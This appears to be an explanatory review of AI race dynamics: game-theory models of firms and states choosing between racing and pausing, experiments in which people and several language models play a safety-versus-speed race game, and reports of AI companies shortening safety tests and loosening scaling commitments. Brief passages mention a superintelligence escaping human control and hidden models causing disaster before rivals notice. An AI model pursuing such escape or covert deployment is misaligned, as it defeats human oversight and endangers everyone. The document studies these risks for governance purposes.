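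A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, each firm's profits grow at *g*(α − β).

Suppose safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race (α − β = 0.1), and the firms discount future profits at 12 per cent a year. Past the threshold, the hazard is a constant λ. Two firms that start level on the threshold can compare two futures:

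- If both pace for ever, profits grow at 5 per cent a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.05) = 14.3 times its current annual profit.
- If both race for ever, profits grow at 10 per cent a year but could end at any time, and each firm is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.10 + λ) times its current annual profit.

Racing is worth 50 with no hazard. At a hazard of 0.05, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year, it is worth 14.3, the same as pacing. At any higher hazard, both firms would be better off if they paced together.

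That comparison only covers what the firms get when they act alike. Each controls only its own speed, so whether they would actually slow down is a separate matter. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the current state of capabilities and safety, and they find two cutoffs for a constant hazard:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has level firms pacing for ever.
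- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff in the example is 0.05, the same as the break-even point. They match because a firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff from joint racing by racing forever, so it won't keep pacing when pacing gives it less. The upper cutoff depends on α, which has no value yet in the example. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the upper cutoff is 0.1.

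| Yearly hazard past the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 25 | Racing only |
| 5% | 14.3 | 14.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 8% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 14.3 | 7.1 | Pacing only |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both firms slow, each gives up some of its own growth but is hurt less by its rival's. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up the same growth without that benefit. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so the more the firms hurt each other by advancing, the wider the range of danger levels at which a firm will slow only if it trusts its rival to slow too.

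Within that range, the firms are in something like the stag hunt described earlier. They can keep pacing if each threatens to race for ever once the other stops pacing. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces until such a rival catches up gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small difference is enough to deter the leader from pacing first. The labs in Gan's model face a similar difficulty, since one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

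A hazard too low to slow the firms can still be terrible for everyone else. In the example, the firms race when the hazard is 4 per cent a year, and the chance of disaster within 20 years is 55 per cent. If they keep racing, disaster is certain eventually. When the hazard is 12 per cent, they have good reason to stay on the threshold, where the danger is zero. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a more dangerous technology can therefore lead to a safer outcome, provided the firms know how dangerous it is. Its firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and firms that also counted some of the harm to society would be easier to slow down.

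Firms also have less reason to pause if they are already past the threshold, because the hazard remains until safety catches up and profits stop growing in the meantime. By the model's formulas, with a hazard of 8 per cent, both firms in the example would rather keep racing if catching up took more than about three years. With a hazard of 12 per cent, they would wait up to about five years. This is awkward for advocates of pacing, many of whom want a slowdown because they think safety has fallen behind.

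When safety research is faster, firms give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04. Firms that care more about the future are at least as willing to pace as those that care less, because the hazard may keep rising as a race continues.

### What a rival cannot see

The threat to race in response to cheating works only if firms notice the cheating. AI companies usually have more capable models in-house than they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider what happens if a model stays hidden for a fixed time before its release. A firm can use that time to race in secret and build up a lead. The rival starts racing once it finds out, but cannot take the lead away.

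Firms can sustain pacing under more secrecy when the hazard is higher. In the example, with a hazard of 8 per cent, they can sustain it as long as models stay hidden for no more than about 11 years. With 5.5 per cent, the limit is about a year and a half, and with 5.1 per cent it is three or four months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives however long models stay hidden. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. Fiercer competition also shortens the limit. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.3, the limit at 8 per cent falls from 11 years to under three.

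Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress. In their calculation, they assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. That assumption is generous for companies that use unreleased models for their own work, because a hidden model could cause a disaster before any rival knew it existed.

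In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. In that model, the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop no later than the point where a little more capability would add less to profits than to the risk.

Rivals that stop of their own accord may still stop very late. In one of the paper's examples, two rational firms know the danger and can see each other perfectly. They share a market that grows as their technology improves, and the hazard rises as they advance. If they split the market equally regardless of which is ahead, they stop after running about a 22 per cent risk of disaster, by the paper's formulas. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, there is an equilibrium in which they run a risk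 of about 78 per cent before stopping.

If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may never stop. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps advancing, so the danger remains. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. They assume the race is so dangerous that each firm would stop at once if the other did. When firms have little trust that their rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race for ever. Better monitoring can backfire at moderate levels of trust because it makes it less risky for a firm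 to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Monitoring has to become faster still before stopping first is worth the risk.

### Why a bigger catastrophe might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper by the finance researcher David Tan that first appeared in December 2025, is much less hopeful. Tan considers two states close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost and wins a prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both suffer the same catastrophe.

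Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100, deploying uses resources worth 10, the system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 300 for each state. A state that deploys first expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 − 10 = −30. A state that lets its rival deploy first expects −0.3 × 300 = −90. Deploying first brings an expected loss, but it is still better by 60 than letting the rival do so. The difference would be the same if the loss from a catastrophe were 3,000.

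Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The state loses the same amount in a catastrophe either way, as the fifth firm did in the previous section. In the example, the suicide region covers prizes from about 14 to 143. Below 14, beating the rival isn't worth the cost of deploying, and above 143, deploying has a positive expected value despite the danger. If the loss from a catastrophe were 3,000, the region would run from 14 to 1,300.

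In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the horror of nuclear war is only a reason not to strike. A state that holds back from deploying AGI can't count on surviving if its rival deploys anyway.

The argument depends mostly on the condition "if its rival deploys anyway". If neither state in the example deploys, each gets 0, which is better than −30. Each deploys only because it expects the other to. Tan says the model is meant to describe this situation, in which the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

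Tan also compares leading and following at the same moment, with the same chance that the system is safe. But safety in the model improves with research time, so the rival's system would be safer if holding back meant that it deployed later. The size of the catastrophe would then matter a great deal. If the loss from a catastrophe is set at 3,000, raising the chance of a safe system from 70 to 72 per cent would cancel the whole advantage of going first.

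Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two measures that would. One is a windfall clause, an agreement to share the gains from AGI with those who did not build it. In the example, the two states would wait as long as is best for them jointly only if the follower received about 47 per cent of the prize. The other is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

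### Why states might choose a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues argued in May 2026 that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, in multiples of the value of a safe victory.

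Suppose two states are equally capable, the loser of the race gets nothing and luck plays a small part. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster does it harm *C*. With one set of the model's parameters, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time, and a win by a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The racing state therefore expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely and expects 0.5, so a state gains by breaking the pause only if *C* is below about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, a state does better to pause only if *C* is at least about 8.9.

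The appendix to the paper gives formulas for both thresholds. For two states that start level, they produce these figures.

| Conditions | A joint pause is stable if *C* is above | Each state pauses even if the other races if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A safe loser keeps 30% of the prize's value, little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |

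Roussel and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds Trust, because a joint pause there depends on what each state expects of the other. Below it is Preemption, where both race, and above it is Safe Harmony, where both pause. When one state is ahead, there can also be Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

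The table uses "luck" for what the paper describes as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in the paper's formulas someone always wins, and the uncertainty only weakens the link between being ahead and winning. Greater uncertainty therefore favours a pause, because it makes rushing less useful. In the model, a joint pause also ends with one state safely reaching superintelligence. A real moratorium that only postponed the problem would be worth less to both states.

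Tan and Roussel disagree mainly about whether a state's restraint changes the risk of catastrophe. In Tan's baseline, it does not. In Roussel's example, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 per cent of the time, and its system is then safe, so pausing cuts the risk from 15 to 12 per cent. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction outweighs everything else.

Roussel's model reproduces Tan's result if one assumption is changed, so that a pausing state can never beat a racing one. Racing against a racing rival is then better than pausing by 0.425, however large *C* is. But a joint pause is still stable once *C* exceeds about 2.3. So the cancellation effect is a strong argument against restraint when a rival is certain to race, but a weak one when the rival would pause too. Tan's assumptions fit the last weeks before an unstoppable deployment better than they fit the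 years before it, when states can still react to each other.

The two papers also imply different effects from a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan expects one to make little difference unless it leads to measures such as deposits or prize-sharing. In Roussel's model, an accident could move both states from Preemption to Trust if it convinced them that losing control would be worse than they had thought, though they would still have to coordinate.

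### Being behind, and knowing it

One side is usually ahead in a race between states, and neither may know by how much. The previous section described a draft by Emery and colleagues on how knowing the gap affects safety. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), gives more detail on when knowing a rival's position is dangerous.

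Whether rivals slow down of their own accord depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 6, and 88 per cent of the time when it is 20. In a case with strong enmity, public knowledge of both states' capabilities made the race safer than secrecy did when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher.

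Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their findings. By 1942, the American and British governments understood much better what a bomb required, and the United States later spent heavily on building one. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would help early on and could become dangerous near the end. Tan similarly expects inspections to calm a race until a laggard learns that its rival is about to deploy.

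Fudenberg and Koh find that openness makes pacing easier, which seems to conflict with this result, but the firms in their model keep watching and responding to each other. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their level of safety once, so they can use information to judge whether cutting corners would benefit them, but not to reward or punish each other. An inspector who reports each side's current speed helps rivals watch and respond. Announcing who is ahead, when rivals can respond only by cutting corners, is closer to what Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about.

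States have sometimes badly misjudged their rivals. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rapidly built up its own arsenal. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far behind they were.

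These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because there is one example for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, and building more missiles is not the same as skimping on safety. The missile race is still a useful warning about AI, since a country that exaggerates its progress to discourage a rival may frighten the rival into going faster.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on the risky version. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete without taking such a large risk.

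In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a closer race is always more dangerous when all the teams know each other's capabilities. Teams in this model cannot wait for better knowledge, so catching up never gives them a safer way to compete. If Stafford and colleagues are right, keeping a hostile and capable rival just behind could be more dangerous than letting it draw level, and leaving it so far behind that it gives up could be safer than either.

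They also found that safety research can backfire. When rivals are holding back from the riskiest technology, making it slightly safer may persuade them to deploy it. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the research's benefit.

A leader might instead offer a laggard something in return for holding back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building weapons. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides gain from keeping it. When the rewards for dominance are high, whether it works depends on how far behind the laggard is.

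### Do rivals believe in the same danger?

In most of these models, the rivals know and agree on how dangerous the technology is. Real decisions depend on what leaders believe, so a government will not slow down for a grave danger it dismisses but might for one it overestimates.

Some heads of AI companies say they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Both answers fit a stag hunt, but an executive who had no intention of stopping could have given the same answers.

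Agreement about the size of the danger is much harder to find. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, in which respondents were divided. Suppose that, with the same gain in speed, one state in their example puts the risk from racing at 15 per cent and the other puts it at 5 per cent. The sceptical state will join a pause only if *C* is above 6.8, and the worried one only if it is above 1.6. If both put *C* at 5, the sceptical state races and the worried one follows, like the two labs in the first section that disagreed about the danger.

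The rival that never stops in *Racing to Ruin* may therefore be rational and just think the danger is small. Doubts about a rival's beliefs can do as much damage as doubts about its honesty, and inspectors can't measure how worried its leaders are, even if they can count its chips.

Rivals can also agree that AI is dangerous while each thinks itself the safer developer. Tan calls the result the saviour's trap. In the earlier example, suppose each state gives its own system a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 60 per cent. Each then believes that letting the rival go first raises the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 40 per cent. This adds 30 points to the appeal of deploying first if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 300, and 300 points if it would mean a loss of 3,000. Each state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and greater fear of catastrophe now speeds up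 the race. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who have all justified competing partly by the need to keep less trustworthy rivals from winning.

States may also differ in how much they would mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind less than democracies, based partly on research about military casualties. If so, a democracy would take more risks when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy. This argument seems weaker for extinction, which would kill the autocrat too. In the United States, Roussel and colleagues point out, an administration also has to win elections every four years, which can favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest.

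Misunderstanding can make these differences worse. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, observes that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. A government that builds a large data centre in case a rival makes a breakthrough may convince the rival that it has decided to race.

Roussel and colleagues believe that concern is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite opinion polls, the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the 28 countries that acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI at a British summit later that year. This is good evidence that the worry has spread, but it doesn't show as clearly that states are closer to stopping. In their model, that depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of the prize,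 and people who come to believe that AI could end civilisation often also come to see controlling it as more valuable. Elon Musk, for example, signed the 2023 letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

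## How do people and AI models behave in experimental races?

The models in the last two sections assume that rivals weigh the danger sensibly and choose whatever serves them best, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to race each other in a simple game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later gave the same game to seven language models.

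### A race worth two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 finished the experiment. Participants raced in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, both simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two unsafe players got 2 points each per round, and two safe players got 1 each. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

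The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further then won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40 per cent risk. The loser faced no risk, regardless of how often they had chosen unsafe development.

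The table shows how many points a player could expect from making the same choice in every round, by the paper's formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, this simplified version of the game is a stag hunt, so a player does best by matching the rival.

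Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions. They expected people to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also planned to measure each person's willingness to take risks beforehand, by having them pick one of six gambles, and expected this to predict how often that person chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, 56 per cent of choices were unsafe in both groups, and people's choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

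The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. In that group, 64 per cent of choices were unsafe, a small but statistically significant difference from the 60 per cent group. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the groups played at different times and 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference was no longer significant.

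### Following the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so some of the patterns may be flukes.

The strongest predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development was the rival's last move. The odds were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 45 per cent chance to 65 per cent. The preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, gives weaker support for this. For players who had just been safe, the estimated effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

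First-round behavior also predicted later behavior, though less strongly. The odds of being unsafe later were about a third higher for people who had been unsafe in the first round. This link weakened and became only marginally significant once the regression controlled for what had happened in the previous round.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has the weakest evidence of the three. In one version of the regression, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Leaving the first-round choice out of the regression raised the p-value to 0.113. Both results apply only when both players had been safe in the previous round. According to the paper's coefficients, the effect nearly disappears if only the rival had been unsafe in that round, and reverses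 if the player had been unsafe.

Falling behind may still have an effect. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people who favour them tend to be in the lead, and that could hide a tendency to gamble when behind. A better test would put some players behind at random. Pham and colleagues reran the regression on the public data and got almost identical coefficients, so the arithmetic is sound, but rerunning it on the same data can't show whether the pattern would appear again with new players.

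### A model with four strategies

To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. It has four strategies:

- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally antisocial safe, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

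They included the last one because many participants had opened with an unsafe move and then responded to their rival, a pattern that earlier models of AI races often left out.

When players in the model reliably copy whoever earns more, the most common strategy is "always unsafe" at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, "conditionally antisocial safe" at 60 per cent, and "conditionally safe" at 90 per cent. "Always safe" does badly at every level because a rival can win the race by half a step by being unsafe once and safe afterwards. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, being unsafe once in a nine-round race gives the rival only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

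According to Pham and colleagues, this version of the model predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels, which is far from how people behaved. The model matches people much better when its players make many mistakes. In the best-fitting version, a player who meets someone earning 50 points more copies that person's strategy only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model shows how copying a rival can sustain carelessness. But its designers chose the strategies after seeing the data and then adjusted the amount of error to fit the results, so the match adds little evidence that people reason this way.

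### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three of Google's fast, cheap Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, 56 per cent for people, and 73 to 83 per cent for the Gemini models.

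The next table shows the share of unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk. The figures for people start from the second round, while those for five of the models cover the whole race.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
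| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The paper's subtitle refers to the "extreme policies" of language models, but not all of them were reckless. Most kept to a narrow range of behaviour or a nearly fixed rule, while people varied widely. Opus 5 is the clearest case, choosing the unsafe option in nearly every decision at low risk and almost never at high risk. Pham and colleagues also used an algorithm to group 760 player records by how similar their first five rounds were. It found eleven patterns. People appeared in all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly safe ones.

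GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its records fitted none of the patterns. On average, it made unsafe choices almost as often as people did, but for different reasons. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict unsafe choices, the rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Sonnet 5 was 51 per cent, close to that for people, although it made unsafe choices far less often.

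Some of the gap in diversity comes from how the comparison is set up, because sixty records from one model given the same instructions are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people.

The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. In separate runs, Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive had a particular attitude to risk. The share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most daring description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. A model's average in this game is therefore a poor guide to what it would do with a different prompt.

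It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven would probably do better.

The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which also models races between more than two companies. When the race is short and unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the model predicts that safe play will win out with two companies if the risk of a setback is above 78 per cent. With five companies, the risk has to be above 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include a company that cuts corners and wins.

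Pham and colleagues tried races of three, four and five companies, but only with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. These figures neither confirm nor refute the prediction, because adding companies also changed what each one earned. All the companies share a fixed number of points each round, and each safe company loses a fixed number. If everyone is safe, each company earns 0.33 points a round in a race of three but loses 0.2 in a race of five.

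In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last, which looks like the fear of falling behind. With the most daring descriptions of the executive, it made them more often when leading or tied (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because unsafe moves put players in the lead, a problem that also makes the human data hard to interpret.

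### From the game to real developers

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much competition adds to carelessness. Measuring that would require some people to play the same game alone, or for a prize that didn't depend on coming first. The experiment does show that people will take large risks in a race even when they can see the danger, since each player's accumulated risk was on the screen in every round. But the 56 per cent figure applies only to this game, where the most players could lose was a few pounds and they kept a £2 fee for taking part whatever happened. People with a company or their lives at stake might be more careful, though the prize would also be far larger.

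One player's setback also did not harm the other, and a player could avoid a setback by coming second. Fernández Domingos and Han give this as one reason why the conditionally safe strategy does well when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Coming second would not protect anyone from a rival's superintelligence that had escaped human control.

Han and colleagues worked out what would change in their model if a setback also hit the careful player. In short races it made little difference, because a careful player who loses to a careless one gets very little anyway. In long races it led to slightly more unsafe play, since being careful no longer kept a player safe. So sharing the danger would not by itself make rivals more cautious, at least in this model. Whether the danger is shared matters much more for deciding which risks are acceptable. In short races where unsafe development is one and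 a half times as fast, they find that the players are better off being unsafe if the risk is below a third. That calculation leaves out everyone who isn't playing, so it can't justify a similar risk of extinction.

Companies also differ from individuals on Prolific. They have boards, lawyers and regulators, and they can negotiate. The role-playing games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* are somewhat closer to this setting. Between 2020 and 2024, small teams played governments and technology companies in 43 games. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and AI companies commissioned or hosted four. When research was public, the simulated companies almost always raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it until the end, and then tried to get governments to pay for it. Players could make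 agreements, but some secretly broke them, and in quite a few games the side in second place attacked the leader.

These games suggest that expertise and the chance to negotiate don't stop people from racing. They are weak evidence of how often people would race, because they rest on the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game. The facilitators designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so some of the racing was built into the game.

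People's tendency to match what their rivals do is the finding most likely to hold outside the laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that strategies that copy the other player's last move are also among the most common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, so the evidence extends well beyond one exploratory regression. The tendency doesn't depend on the size of the prize or on players enjoying risk. It also gives some reason for hope, because participants were more likely to be careful after their rival had been.

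## Have AI companies traded safety for speed?

AI companies have shortened safety tests and weakened some of their promises while competing hard. It is harder to show that competition was the reason, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous staff or the companies themselves, and both have reasons to slant their accounts.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, went through six months of tests, but testers had only days for OpenAI's o3 model. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester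 thought the company should have been getting more cautious instead (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

Short tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Testers found such capabilities in GPT-4 two months into testing, according to a person who knew about the tests and was cited by Windows Central. The same article cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for another model, GPT-4o, before its safety team had run the tests. That may be more worrying than the length of any test, because testers have little power to change a launch once the company has invited people to celebrate it.

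Tests can get shorter without getting worse. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations faster, and its staff had much more experience of testing by 2025 than when they first examined GPT-4. But the newspaper's sources said the tests had also become less thorough, which greater efficiency wouldn't explain.

The timing fits the claim that competition led OpenAI to shorten its tests. OpenAI did much of its testing of GPT-4 before November 2022, when the launch of ChatGPT set off the current commercial race. But since then OpenAI has also gained hundreds of millions of users and begun releasing models far more often. A company with that many users might have shortened its tests even without rivals.

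Some safety documents also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a comparable document. Google explained that its release was experimental, and OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Neither company mentioned competition in its explanation. A late document is weaker evidence of carelessness than a short test, because the company may have run the tests but not yet written them up. Until it publishes the results, though, outsiders cannot check them.

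### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish policies that state which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they will then apply. Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework. It wrote there that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) noted that critics singled out this line. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, would publicly acknowledge any adjustment, and would still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

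The clause explicitly links the change to competition, because a rival's conduct triggers it. But it only permits OpenAI to lower its standards, and is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. The clause could discourage a rival from cutting corners, since the rival would know that OpenAI might follow and cancel the advantage, or it could reassure the rival that cutting corners would soon be normal.

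Anthropic went further with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. According to the original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the company loosened some of the rules over the next two and a half years.

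| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Frequent tests were crowding out more thorough ones |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risks that Level 3 covers |
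| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | A "collective action problem" |

None of the first three reasons refers to competition. The timing of the May 2025 change is awkward, because Anthropic first put Level 3 into effect that same month. The company may have relaxed the rule because it was about to become burdensome, or it may not have noticed that the rule made little sense until it had to apply it.

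In the February 2026 change, by contrast, Anthropic kept a list of safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

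Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

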